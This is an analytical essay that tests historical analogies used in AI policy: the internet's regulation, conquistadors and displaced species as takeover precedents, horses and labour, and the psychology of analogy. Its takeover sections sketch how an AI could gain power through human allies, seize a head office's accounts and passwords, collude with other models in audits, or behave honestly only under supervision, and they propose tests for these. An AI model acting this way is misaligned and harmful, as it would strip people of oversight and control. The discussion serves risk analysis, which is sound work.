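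The 1990s also offer less support than Thierer suggests for overriding state laws. Section 230 overrode conflicting state law on liability. The 1996 Act overrode state rules that kept new telephone companies out, but it also put new duties on the established ones. *Beyond Preemption*, by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which wants a national AI standard, describes the result as preemption "coupled with a comprehensive national framework". A law that removed state AI rules without replacing them would follow only half of that precedent.

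#### Europe

Cruz says that Europe chose a "heavy-handed prior approval" approach to the internet. He notes that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 per cent larger. He attributes virtually all of the difference to technology and shale oil and gas.

Population growth explains part of the gap between the American and European economies. Since 1993 the American population has grown by about 30 per cent, and that of today's European Union by about 6 per cent. Even if output per person had grown equally fast in both, the American economy would have become nearly a quarter larger than the European one (1.30 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 1.23). Much of the rest depends on exchange rates, and most of the gap disappears after adjusting for lower prices in Europe.

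A European directive of 2000 forbade governments to require prior authorization for online services, so it is also wrong to describe Europe's approach as "prior approval". The directive protected companies that host other people's content, provided they removed illegal material once they knew about it.

In the 1990s the larger difference was in the telephone system. Most of western Europe opened its telephone markets to full competition only in 1998, and people usually paid for local calls by the minute. At 2 pence a minute, 20 hours online would have cost a British customer £24 a month on top of any subscription. Europe in these years is at least as good an example of too little competition among telephone network owners as it is of too much regulation.

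The comparison is fairer for later years. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that Europe's 2018 privacy law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new apps. Some of those apps may have been no loss, since the law was meant to stop companies from misusing data, but a fall that large probably included useful products too. Europe also has many languages and less venture capital, so nobody can say how much of its weakness in technology comes from regulation.

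### Harms and institutions

Critics of the precedent often make two independent objections together. They argue that the internet did not turn out so well, and that its success needed more government than people remember. If the harms were large, the outcome does little to recommend light regulation, whatever caused it. If institutions mattered, copying only the absence of rules may fail to produce even the good results.

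Privacy is the clearest harm, because Clinton's officials had said what should happen if self-regulation failed. Congress protected children under 13 in 1998. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission reported that only a fifth of a sample of commercial websites followed its basic privacy practices even in part, and asked for a general law, which Congress has never passed. Senator Jerry Moran, a fellow Republican, still lamented this at Cruz's hearing in 2025, according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. In Government Technology, the privacy advocate Alan Butler similarly criticizes the White House's 2026 plan for AI for lacking general privacy protections. Anyone who proposes to start with self-regulation and legislate later if necessary has to explain why Congress would act this time.

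The other main harm is market concentration. Brookings describes how companies that grew on open networks built closed ones, bought competitors and favoured their own products. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Vermeer relates such problems to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can easily change a new technology but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change.

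The same institution can also be responsible for both the success and the harm. Section 230 let small websites host other people's words without hiring lawyers, and it also protects large platforms when people sue over what users post. The White House now wants similar protection for AI developers. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the White House framework would shield them from lawsuits, and Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* explains that the shield would apply when other people use their models unlawfully.

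The analogy to Section 230 is only partial, because a chatbot composes its own answers, whereas a website that hosts a defamatory post did not write it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't cover what generative AI produces. The analogy is closer when a criminal uses a model to write a fraudulent email, since the user decides to commit the crime, but the model still composes the text.

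### Who is the telephone company?

In 1980 the FCC freed the companies that used the network and restricted the company that owned it. Treating AI like the internet could therefore mean either freeing an AI firm or restricting it, depending on whether the firm is more like the network's users or its owner. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* notes that regulators of the telegraph and telephone did not regulate the wires and switches themselves, but did examine whether access to them was "just and reasonable". For AI, three kinds of company might face the same test.

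| Company | Who depends on it | Whether it competes with its customers | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, above all Nvidia | Cloud firms and model developers | Rarely | AMD's chips, or those that Google and Amazon design |
| Cloud firms, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Model developers, and most businesses that use AI | Yes, since they also sell AI models and applications | Specialists such as CoreWeave, or a private data centre |
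| Model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Firms that build applications on their models | Yes, for example in coding tools | Rival models, including ones that anyone can download |

Chip makers have great market power, but they are the least like AT&T, because they have little reason to ruin the companies that buy from them. A new model developer may have to rent computers from a cloud firm that sells a competing model, so for that developer the cloud firms are the closest match to AT&T. For a start-up that builds applications, the model developer is the closer match.

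In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a company that makes a coding tool, Anthropic sharply cut Windsurf's direct access to Claude at a few days' notice. A telephone company could not lawfully have done this to a dial-up internet provider, but no comparable rule applied to Anthropic. Windsurf survived because it could offer its customers other models and buy some access to Claude through third parties, whereas a dial-up provider had no other wires into its customers' homes.

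That difference weakens the case for treating model developers as carriers. Brookings notes that competition and open models are reducing profits on models. It still wants an expert agency to guarantee access to computing power and models on fair and equal terms, because it expects the largest companies to use their position to capture the market for applications. Nvidia, the cloud firms and the model developers have no general duty to provide such access in the United States today, so AI has no counterpart to the Computer Inquiries on this point.

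A duty of equal access would also be riskier for AI. Under such a duty, a carrier might connect a fraudster, but a model developer might have to serve someone who wanted help with a cyberattack. Brookings would make exceptions for safety and national security. A regulator would then have to judge whether a developer had refused a customer for being dangerous or for being a competitor.

Most of the state bills that Cruz and Thierer want Congress to override are about other matters. Fiefia's bill, as Keith describes it, would make AI companies publish their safety procedures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The internet's early history is a weak guide to such rules because an internet provider's failures were rarely dangerous. If our provider's modems broke down, 500 people spent an evening offline. Vermeer thinks the internet's model of governance may suit AI that poses minimal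 risks, so anyone who cites that model against safety rules first has to show that the risks are small.

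## Conquest and displaced species as precedents for AI takeover

People who fear an AI takeover expect a failure from which nobody could recover. They cite precedents in which the losers faced something more capable: a few hundred Spaniards overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires, humans wiped out other species, and engines replaced horses.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who objects to the term "outside view", wrote a post for the research group AI Impacts about three conquerors of the early 16th century. He was answering people who thought that an AI could take over only if it had godlike technology, or more power than the rest of the world combined. His argument runs roughly like this:

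1. Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean each defeated much larger powers within a few years.
2. Their technology was better than their opponents', and so was their skill in strategy and diplomacy, but neither was vastly better.
3. They knew little about the places they attacked, and they fought among themselves.
4. So a small force with a moderate advantage can sometimes conquer a much larger society.
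5. An AI could have a moderate advantage over people, so a takeover is less implausible than it sounds.

Kokotajlo says that the cases prove nothing about AI, though he finds them suggestive. He is using them as a warning, not a prediction.

Kokotajlo doesn't think technology was enough to conquer Mexico. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken it over if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and gone home. He guesses that the Europeans also had practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for about a century.

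The table gives rough numbers for each campaign. The lower figure for the Spanish landing in Mexico and the higher figure for the one in Peru come from Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* (2025), a blog post that Kokotajlo recommends.

| Campaign | Europeans | Local allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés lands in Mexico, 1519 | 400 to 500 | None at first | An empire of about 6 million people |
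| Siege of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, 1521 | 900 to 1,300 | 50,000 to 200,000 | 80,000 to 300,000 warriors |
| Pizarro enters Inca territory, 1532 | 168 to 180 | Few at first, thousands later | A larger empire than the Aztec one, in the middle of a civil war |
| Afonso's campaigns in the Indian Ocean, 1507 to 1515 | Usually about 1,000 | Varied | Port cities and the states behind them |

The numbers for the Spanish forces are fairly reliable, but those for the other armies are not. Much of the evidence comes from the conquerors, who had reason to inflate the armies they beat and to say little about the armies that helped them. In *500 years after Aztec rule, Mexico confronts a complicated anniversary*, the historian Andrés Reséndez (2021) describes one of Cortés's letters to the king as a monument to exaggeration and "shameless lying".

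### The allied armies

Most of the people who defeated the Aztecs were not Spanish. On the figures above, Spaniards made up about 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. Reséndez puts them at no more than one or two per cent of the forces in the field, and describes the war as a struggle between shifting coalitions of city-states, one of which included a handful of Spaniards.

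The most important ally was Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo (2021) writes in *Native conquistadors* that the invasion would have been impossible without such allies. Tlaxcala supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a refuge, which Cortés needed in the summer of 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed perhaps half of his Spaniards. Other peoples helped by staying out of the fighting, and Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, part of a history textbook, counts hundreds of thousands of these "passive allies".

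In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall attributes the conquest mainly to disease, divisions among the native peoples, and steel swords (the passage is reproduced in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors*, 2012). He thinks the expeditions of Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. Guns mattered less, because they were scarce and the powder got wet. A reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* found Restall less convincing when he disputed the superiority of Spanish arms.

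Kokotajlo denies that he picked a few successes out of many failures, but Restall contradicts him here too, writing that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. In 1534, for example, Pedro de Alvarado tried to seize the north of the Inca empire. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Jason Dyck, 2024) recounts that Alvarado lost many people in the snow of the Andes and then found that a rival had got there first. In 1513, Afonso attacked Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, but could not take it, so he never completed his plan to control the region's trade.

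These failures suggest that any one attempt is less likely to succeed, but they don't refute Kokotajlo's argument, which requires only that conquest by a small force is sometimes possible. Spain could also keep trying after a defeat, because each one lost it only a single expedition. If many AI systems had the chance to attempt a takeover over the years, and people could not reverse a success, the overall risk could still be substantial even if each attempt had a low chance of succeeding.

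#### Disease and disorder

Readers of the post objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached central Mexico only after Cortés had occupied Tenochtitlan, that it also struck his allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's victories. The dates support him on Mexico. Smallpox came with troops who landed in 1520, according to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, and then killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. For a while Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of "chaos & disruption", but he dropped that restriction after reading three history books.

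He should probably have kept the limit for the American cases. Pizarro arrived in an empire already suffering from an epidemic and a war between two brothers for the throne. Afonso's campaigns fit the conclusion without the limit, but they are less like a takeover, because he captured ports that his ships could supply and defend and left the inland empires alone.

### Licences and investors

Restall calls the conquistadors "armed entrepreneurs". Most were not paid soldiers. Of the 47 founders of Panama whom the historian James Lockhart analyzed, only three had military occupations, and the rest were mainly merchants, clerks and craftsmen (cited in Grinder and Cooper, *Conquistadorial Entrepreneurship*, 2016). The members of an expedition formed a company, usually under a notarized contract, and shared the plunder. Pizarro, his partner Diego de Almagro and a financier in Panama put up most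 of the money for Peru.

The Spanish crown gave conquerors legal authority. On 26 July 1529 it licensed Pizarro "to discover and conquer Peru", according to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, and made him governor of Peru before he had conquered it. A leader who set out with only a local governor's permission could later apply to the crown for the governorship, according to *The conqueror-governor* (2018). Cortés had defied the governor of Cuba, so he had to win the king's approval after the fact.

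Kokotajlo was astonished that no local ruler managed to split the Spaniards and prevail, even though the Spaniards fought one another constantly. These arrangements may be part of the reason. A Spaniard's land, title and share of the gold were worth something only if other Spaniards recognized them, so changing sides meant giving them up.

AI systems have no close counterpart to the royal licence. The law doesn't let an AI own a company or hold office, so an AI would need people to sign its contracts and hold its money. This is a real obstacle, and people can strengthen it, for instance by making banks identify who controls an account. But legal authority did little to stop Cortés. The governor of Cuba sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors.

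### What the conquests imply for AI

The historians' account weakens any argument that superior ability is enough to take over. Cortés had five hundred men among six million people. They joined a war that tens of thousands of local soldiers already wanted to fight, and still nearly lost. An AI that was smarter than people but had no human followers would be in a much worse position than Cortés was.

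The same account makes a takeover through human allies easier to imagine. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a conflict in which only one side has AI advisers, where that side wins and the advisers end up in charge. Such an AI would need a company or government that wanted to beat its rivals and was willing to give the AI more and more authority in return for help, but it would not need an army of robots.

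Carballo rejects the old charge that the Tlaxcalans were traitors. In their experience, a victorious city demanded taxes and left the losers' politics, religion and trade largely alone. They reasonably expected the Spaniards to do the same, but Spain intended to rule directly. Tlaxcala did keep some self-government for the rest of the century, so the alliance had some value. Someone who works with an AI could make a similar mistake by assuming its aims resemble those of human partners.

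After Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, he also had the help of Inca officials, who kept obeying the emperor's orders even though Pizarro now dictated them. The Inca state's strong central government may have made it easier to seize than the scattered Maya kingdoms, the last of which held out until 1697. An AI that gained control of a head office's accounts and passwords could similarly exploit employees' habit of obeying orders from above.

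### Extinct species

Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and argues that people's fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their book, arguing that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

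The comparison with displaced animals doesn't assume that AI would hate humans. People who clear a forest for farmland usually have nothing against the frogs, but they want the land and the frogs can't stop them.

Being useful doesn't reliably protect a species. Europeans first described Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, in 1741. Fur hunters in the North Pacific relied on its meat, but no crew gained by sparing an animal that the next crew would eat, and by about 1768 the hunters had killed the last one.

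This precedent leaves out institutions that the losing side never had. People can own property, sue, vote and bargain, but sea cows could do none of these things to protect themselves from hunters. Companies also choose how to train an AI and whether to release it, whereas gorillas had no part in creating humans. Freitas-Groff's range of 0 to 67 per cent for the share of species that a newly capable species wipes out therefore comes entirely from cases in which the victims had no such protection.

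Some animals did eventually get legal protection. Hunters had reduced the American bison from tens of millions to about a thousand by 1889, and it survived because ranchers kept herds and governments banned hunting. But the bison had no say in this and depended on people who cared about them and could restrain the rest. Soares doubts that training will make AIs care about people in this way. When his interviewer pointed out that chatbots mostly seem helpful, he answered that natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people with the desires it gave them invented contraception.

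### Horses and engines

The economist Wassily Leontief used horses to make a narrower point about work. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would become less important in production, just as horses had become less important in farming until tractors replaced them all. In a longer passage that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces, he says a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions.

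For a long time, new technology increased the demand for horses. By 1900 the United States had more than 21 million horses and mules, six times as many as in 1840, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Labor in the Second Machine Age*. Railways killed off the long-distance coaches, but goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Then the internal combustion engine arrived, and it could do nearly everything a horse did. The number of American horses was 70 per cent below its peak by 1950 and 85 per cent below by 1960.

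Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, noticed that a common productivity statistic hid the decline of horse labor. Suppose a district harvests 1,000 tonnes of grain with 100 horses, and later harvests the same amount with 20 horses and some tractors. Output per horse has risen from 10 tonnes to 50, although the remaining horses are no better than before and will soon be replaced too. Rising output per worker is therefore poor evidence that workers' jobs are safe.

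Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least bad compared with machines. The essay on horses shows why this may not be enough:

1. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or move 5 ton-miles of freight (one ton-mile is a ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles.
2. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, because an acre costs it 5 ton-miles of freight and costs the tractor 10.
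3. A farmer with 3 acres to plough can give the horse one of them. This frees the tractor to move 10 more ton-miles.
4. If freight pays 20 cents a ton-mile, the horse has earned $2. If it costs $3 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it.

A person's wage could likewise fall below the cost of living, even with plenty of tasks left to do. Maxwell Tabarrok argues that AGI would not make human labour worthless, and in *What About The Horses?* (2025) he says that horses were one of the most common objections he received. Brad DeLong gives a more moderate answer in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (2026), where he says that people can be both "horses and coal". Steam engines increased the demand for coal, and AI may increase the demand for some workers while replacing others. That seems right as long as AI remains a partial substitute for human labour.

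The number of horses fell because their owners chose not to replace them. In 1940, inspected meat plants slaughtered only 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms, so many of the others probably worked until they died. Horses also owned nothing, so they could not live on savings when they lost their work, even though the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. People can own shares in the companies that replace them, vote for a pension and decide for themselves whether to have children. These differences make the horse precedent weak evidence about what happens to people after wages collapse, though it is still good evidence that such a collapse can happen.

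### Whether the institutions would hold

Pessimists reply that powerful people tend to respect property, votes and courts while they need the other side's cooperation or can be punished for breaking the rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. If AI replaced workers, soldiers and officials, governments would have less reason to listen to their citizens. British workers gained much of their political power in the 19th century, when employers depended on their labor.

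The Cherokee are a harder case for optimists than any animal because they had the institutions that the sea cow lacked. By the 1820s they had a written constitution, farms, a newspaper and treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their land. The federal government did not protect them, and in 1838 soldiers forced some 16,000 of them to leave. Thousands died. Their institutions did not stop the people who commanded the soldiers, who wanted the land and did not need its owners.

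The best answer to the pessimists is that many people already live well without being needed. A retired couple do no paid work, but the bank doesn't seize their savings, because if it could, everyone else's property would be at risk too. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that people should care more about sharing laws with future AIs than sharing values. AIs that traded with one another would rely on secure contracts, and robbing people might undermine the legal system that enforces them.

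This answer works only if AIs can't easily exclude people from the system. The American South before 1865 had secure property and busy courts for white people but denied both to the people it enslaved. AIs could exclude people in a similar way, since they could easily tell a person from a machine. Police officers and judges also expect to grow old, which gives them a personal reason to protect pensioners, but an AI would have no such reason. Institutions are therefore a reason for hope mainly while people, or AIs that reliably obey the law, enforce them. Unlike the Aztecs and the Cherokee, people can decide how much power to hand over before the stronger party has it.

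### Evidence from AI systems

Much depends on how AI agents treat rules they could break unnoticed. A developer could put an agent in charge of other people's money, leave it an easy way to steal, and compare how it behaves under open supervision with how it behaves when it has good reason to think nobody is checking. If it is honest only under supervision, property law will protect people only as long as they can supervise it. The agent may behave well because it recognizes the test, so a theft would be more informative than honest behavior.

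Kokotajlo expects AIs to be good at coordinating, even while they compete. Researchers could test this by having one model audit another and counting how often the auditor reports misconduct, both when the models come from the same company and when they come from different ones. Models that covered for each other would resemble the conquistadors, who quarrelled but stayed on the same side. If the models reported each other instead, people could use some AIs to restrain the rest.

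The Spanish alliance with Tlaxcala suggests watching people as well as AI systems. It would be a bad sign if employees began breaking their employers' rules to give AI agents passwords or money because the agents had persuaded them or made them richer. Experiments on whether a chatbot can change someone's opinion are less relevant, since the Tlaxcalans acted out of self-interest.

AI's dependence on people is easier to measure. In 2026 people still build the chips, repair the power lines and run the factories that AI relies on, so an AI that turned against everyone would soon break down. Fable 5.2's success on two in five freelance projects suggests that office workers will lose their leverage before electricians do. Robots that could maintain a power grid without human help would change this assessment far more than another high score on an office task.

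Courts could also find out whether they can still enforce a judgment against an AI company without using that company's AI. If a judge ordered a model shut down, and the police, the bank and the data centre all needed that model to carry out the order, the court could enforce it only if the model cooperated.

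## Which institutions drop out, and why

People leave institutions out of all six precedents, from the cotton mills to the conquest of Mexico, although the omission doesn't always matter. Some arguments leave them out of several precedents at once. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) argues against strict regulation of AI on the grounds that the great technological advances of the last two hundred years did not lead to widespread job losses, instability or diminished human worth. But governments also passed factory laws, legalized unions and introduced unemployment insurance in those two centuries, so the record doesn't show what the same advances would have done without those institutions.

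| Precedent and claimed outcome | What people leave out | Who leaves it out | Does the omission change the conclusion? | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialization: machines made workers richer, or kept them poor for decades | Factory Acts, legal unions and the vote; in the gloomy version, the fact that workers have these today | Optimists such as Melugin and Nighohossian; pessimists who expect another Engels' pause | Yes for child labour. Less for average wages, which began to rise before most workers could vote | Votes and benefits exist in rich democracies. Unions are weak in the United States |
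| Electricity: factories took forty years to benefit, so AI will be slow too | Regulated utilities, high schools and public loans for rural lines | People who cite only the delay | It changes the timing. Loans may have reached many farms ten years early | Networks and devices exist. Few settled rules cover work that an agent does alone |
| The bomb: a crash programme worked, and deterrence then kept the peace | Public ownership, command systems, the hotline and arms treaties | Advocates of an AI Manhattan Project; people who credit only the fear of destruction | Yes for the programme, since companies have a stake in continuing. Less clearly for the peace, which held for years before the hotline | A leaders' hotline, but no treaty that limits the most capable AI |
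| Nuclear inspection: inspectors kept the bomb to nine states | American security guarantees and export-control clubs | People who give the short case for an "IAEA for AI" | Yes. Inspectors could report a violation but gave states little reason to give up the bomb | Chip export controls, but nothing like the guarantees |
| The internet: it flourished because government left it alone | Public funding, telephone rules and the break-up of AT&T | Senator Cruz | Yes for companies that own networks. Less for companies that use them | No general duty on cloud firms or model developers to serve rivals on equal terms |
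| Conquest and displaced species: the more capable side takes over | Cortés's local allies and the crown's licences; with animals, the property, votes and courts that people have | People who tell it as a few hundred Spaniards against an empire, or who compare people with gorillas and horses | Allies change how a takeover might happen. Courts and votes make one less likely while somebody enforces them | The institutions exist, but may weaken if AI replaces the people who enforce them |

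### What the omissions have in common

Institutions that came long after an invention are easy to leave out, because an account of the invention can end before they appear. Parliament created factory inspectors decades after the first cotton mills, the US government began lending for power lines to farms 53 years after Edison started selling power, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. But lateness doesn't explain the omissions in analogies to the internet and the conquest of Peru, because the telephone rules were in place before the internet and Pizarro had his licence before the conquest.

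Other institutions are left out because they belonged to a different sector. Telephone law helped dial-up providers, grain tariffs affected what a weaver's wage could buy, and military alliances produced some of the results that people credit to nuclear inspectors. A history of the internet that starts with computers may leave out the price of a local call. If AI follows this pattern, some of the institutions that shape it will be in banking, electricity or company law, and a list of AI laws will omit them.

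Some omissions help the speaker's argument. Cruz wants fewer rules, and he leaves out the rule that telephone lines be sold on equal terms. Other omissions don't help. Advocates of an AI agency often leave out export controls and security guarantees, which would support their view that governments can restrain a technology. People who expect AI to spread slowly also have no obvious reason to leave out a 1936 loan to a farmers' cooperative.

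Optimists usually leave out institutions that existed in the past, while pessimists often leave out those that exist now. For example, in a working paper for the Hoover Institution's history group, Matthew Lowenstein uses the domestication of horses to argue that neither trade nor competition among superintelligent AIs is likely to protect people. The analogy leaves out property and courts, which people have and horses did not.

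Saying that the missing institutions worked in the background explains little, because people tend to call an institution "background" after they have overlooked it. An analogy can also mention an institution without giving it credit. Dickinson lists the elevator among the technologies that provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and wants to protect the future from the law. But the elevator legislation included safety inspections, which are one reason few passengers now worry about falling.

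In most of the rows, leaving out the institutions affects conclusions about how soon people benefited, who benefited or which policy to copy, but rarely about whether the technology was powerful. The omission is therefore more serious in an argument about regulation than in one about what AI will be able to do. The six cases can't show how often people forget institutions, because all six are famous and institutions mattered in each. A row for the calculator and the slide rule would have almost no institutions to list.

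Some writers do focus on institutions. Brookings calls the policy and regulatory response to earlier inventions "a crucial variable" in limiting their harm, and Vermeer compares four technologies partly by the norms and public-private partnerships that developed around them.

### Which past cases come to mind

Psychologists have studied how people find a useful analogy in memory. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about treating a tumour with rays. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its way, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Some students had first read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would blow up a large force, so he split his army into small groups that took different roads and arrived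 at the same time.

In one experiment, 27 students memorized this story and two irrelevant ones, then tried to solve the tumour problem. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of those found the full solution. Of the 15 who weren't told this, one found the full solution and two found part of it. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, so the students who failed without the hint had the answer in memory but didn't think to use it. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped. Gick and Holyoak warned against generalizing too far from a single target problem.

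Analogies also affected which other ideas people had. Students told to use the general's story offered 1.2 other solutions on average, compared with 2.1 among students who had read no story. One vivid precedent may therefore narrow the options people consider, though Ada Palmer is probably right that history can widen them. The students may also have stopped looking once they had an answer that worked. In another experiment, students had to invent the general's plan themselves. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down one road in turn, ten then proposed spreading the rays out over time, which would harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumour, compared with only three of the other 21.

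All 27 students in the memory experiment recalled that many roads led to the fortress, the condition that made the general's plan possible. A short story with a striking image is easier to remember than telephone regulation, but the result suggests that people can remember an enabling condition if someone tells them about it. Many people who cite the internet have probably never heard of the Computer Inquiries, rather than heard of them and forgotten.

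Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, tested what kind of likeness brings an old story to mind. They had 30 students read 32 stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses, the hawk gives him some feathers for his arrows, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any old one they were reminded of. For the hawk, the new story came in several versions:

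- **Same plot, different characters.** A country attacks its neighbour with badly aimed missiles, the neighbour offers to sell it computers, and it promises never to attack again.
- **Similar characters, different plot.** An eagle gives a sportsman some feathers so that he won't attack eagles, and he later shoots her with an arrow that carries them.

The students recalled the old story 78 per cent of the time when the new one had similar characters, and 44 per cent of the time when it had a similar plot. Yet when they judged how well they could draw conclusions from one story about the other, they gave the pairs with similar plots 4.4 out of 5 and the pairs with similar characters only 2.8.

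Trench, Tavernini and colleagues, in *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*, report that the advantage of surface similarity may come partly from the materials, because the stories meant to match only on the surface also shared some structure. The eagle story, for example, keeps the gift and the shooting. Even so, surface similarity probably affects which precedents people choose for AI. People use chatbots over the internet, and some internet companies make them, so the internet comes to mind sooner than a 1966 proceeding about telephone lines.

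These experiments measured which story people recalled, not which parts of it they left out, so they are better at explaining why someone thinks of the internet than why that person doesn't mention the FCC.

#### Experts

Experts draw better analogies in their own field. In *Analogy Generation in Science Experts and Novices*, Goldwater, Gentner and colleagues (2021) asked people to complete the sentence "A balloon floating is like … because …". They asked some people for any analogy and others for one based on a shared cause. A good answer was hot water rising in a cold sea, because both the water and the balloon are less dense than what surrounds them. Differences in density also drive much of what geoscientists study.

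| Group and question | Gave a causal analogy without prompting | Gave one when asked for a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expert geoscientists, balloon | 79% | 79% |
| Less experienced geoscientists, balloon | 48% | 54% |
| Vision scientists, balloon | 4% | 71% |
| Non-scientists, balloon | 3% | 16% |
| Expert geoscientists, catching a cold | 8% | 55% |

For the balloon, the figures count only correct causes. The researchers recruited the groups in different ways and changed the instructions slightly between them, but these differences probably don't explain such large gaps. Geoscientists did not reason better about everything, since they mostly compared symptoms or chance events when asked about colds, until someone told them to think about causes.

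People can know a case well and still not think of it when it is relevant. In a study by Trench and Minervino that Goldwater and colleagues review, people faced problems that resembled the plots of films they had seen many times. They used the film in 70 per cent of trials when the problem shared surface details with it, but in only 15 per cent when just the underlying structure matched.

An AI researcher who cites the nuclear arms race is reasoning outside their field, much like a geoscientist who has to explain a cold. The researcher may know a great deal about models and still pick a historical case for its visible features. A historian of telephone regulation would be more likely to think of the rules on access to lines. For people without that historical knowledge, the simplest help is a direct question about causes. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*,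 add that comparing two cases brings out their shared structure, whereas people who study one case at a time are mostly reminded of others that look like it.

### Vietnam

Better memory would not help much if leaders only use history to defend what they have already decided. Yuen Foong Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, tested this on the American decisions to escalate the war in Vietnam in 1965. He used interviews and newly declassified documents to compare the options officials considered with the lessons they drew from three earlier episodes:

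- **Munich, 1938.** Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and a larger war followed. The lesson was not to give in.
- **Korea, 1950 to 1953.** American troops saved the South, but China entered the war when they advanced too far north. The lesson was to fight, within limits.
- **Dien Bien Phu, 1954.** Vietnamese forces defeated the French. The lesson was that a Western army could lose.

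Khong concluded that the analogies helped officials make decisions, not just justify them. Munich was a reason to intervene, but it didn't favour a particular form of intervention. The Korean analogy did, and President Johnson's gradual escalation, which aimed to avoid drawing in China, fits its lesson. A reviewer of Khong's book thought the evidence was strongest for how officials rejected options.

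Private records are especially useful here. In *Beware of Munich*, Khong (2021) quotes a note that Johnson scribbled to himself, with nobody to persuade: "To give in = another Munich." The note went on to name Thailand as the next place where the United States would have to fight. Mike Mansfield, a senator and an old friend of the president, told him more than once that Vietnam was not another Munich, but failed to convince him.

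The analogy between Korea and Vietnam also left out institutions. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, pointed out in a memo that the United States had fought in Korea under a UN mandate, with troops from many allies and a stable government in the South, and that it had none of these in Vietnam. Ball had told his colleagues about these differences, so forgetfulness does not explain the omission.

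Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, tested the influence of the Munich and Vietnam analogies on members of Congress and reached a different conclusion. In a passage that David and Prémont quote, they call analogies mostly "post-hoc justifications" for choices that ideology and party loyalty had determined. Historians Against the War's *The Munich Analogy and the Persian Gulf War* adds that presidents avoided mentioning Munich when they saw a greater risk of war with the Soviet Union or China, as Eisenhower did during the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Hungary also resembled Munich, so resemblance alone does not explain when presidents used the analogy.

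Both findings could be right, because they concern different people. Johnson was choosing among several options in private, while members of Congress vote in public under pressure from their parties. A senator who cites the internet at a hearing is more like the members of Congress, so his speech is weak evidence of how he formed his view. Private messages would be more informative, and lawsuits have revealed a few. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to ask whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman then ran, should begin "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman wanted a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world and the people who built it to earn what they might at a start-up. So even in private he cited the Manhattan Project but left out its public ownership, though he was trying to persuade Musk.

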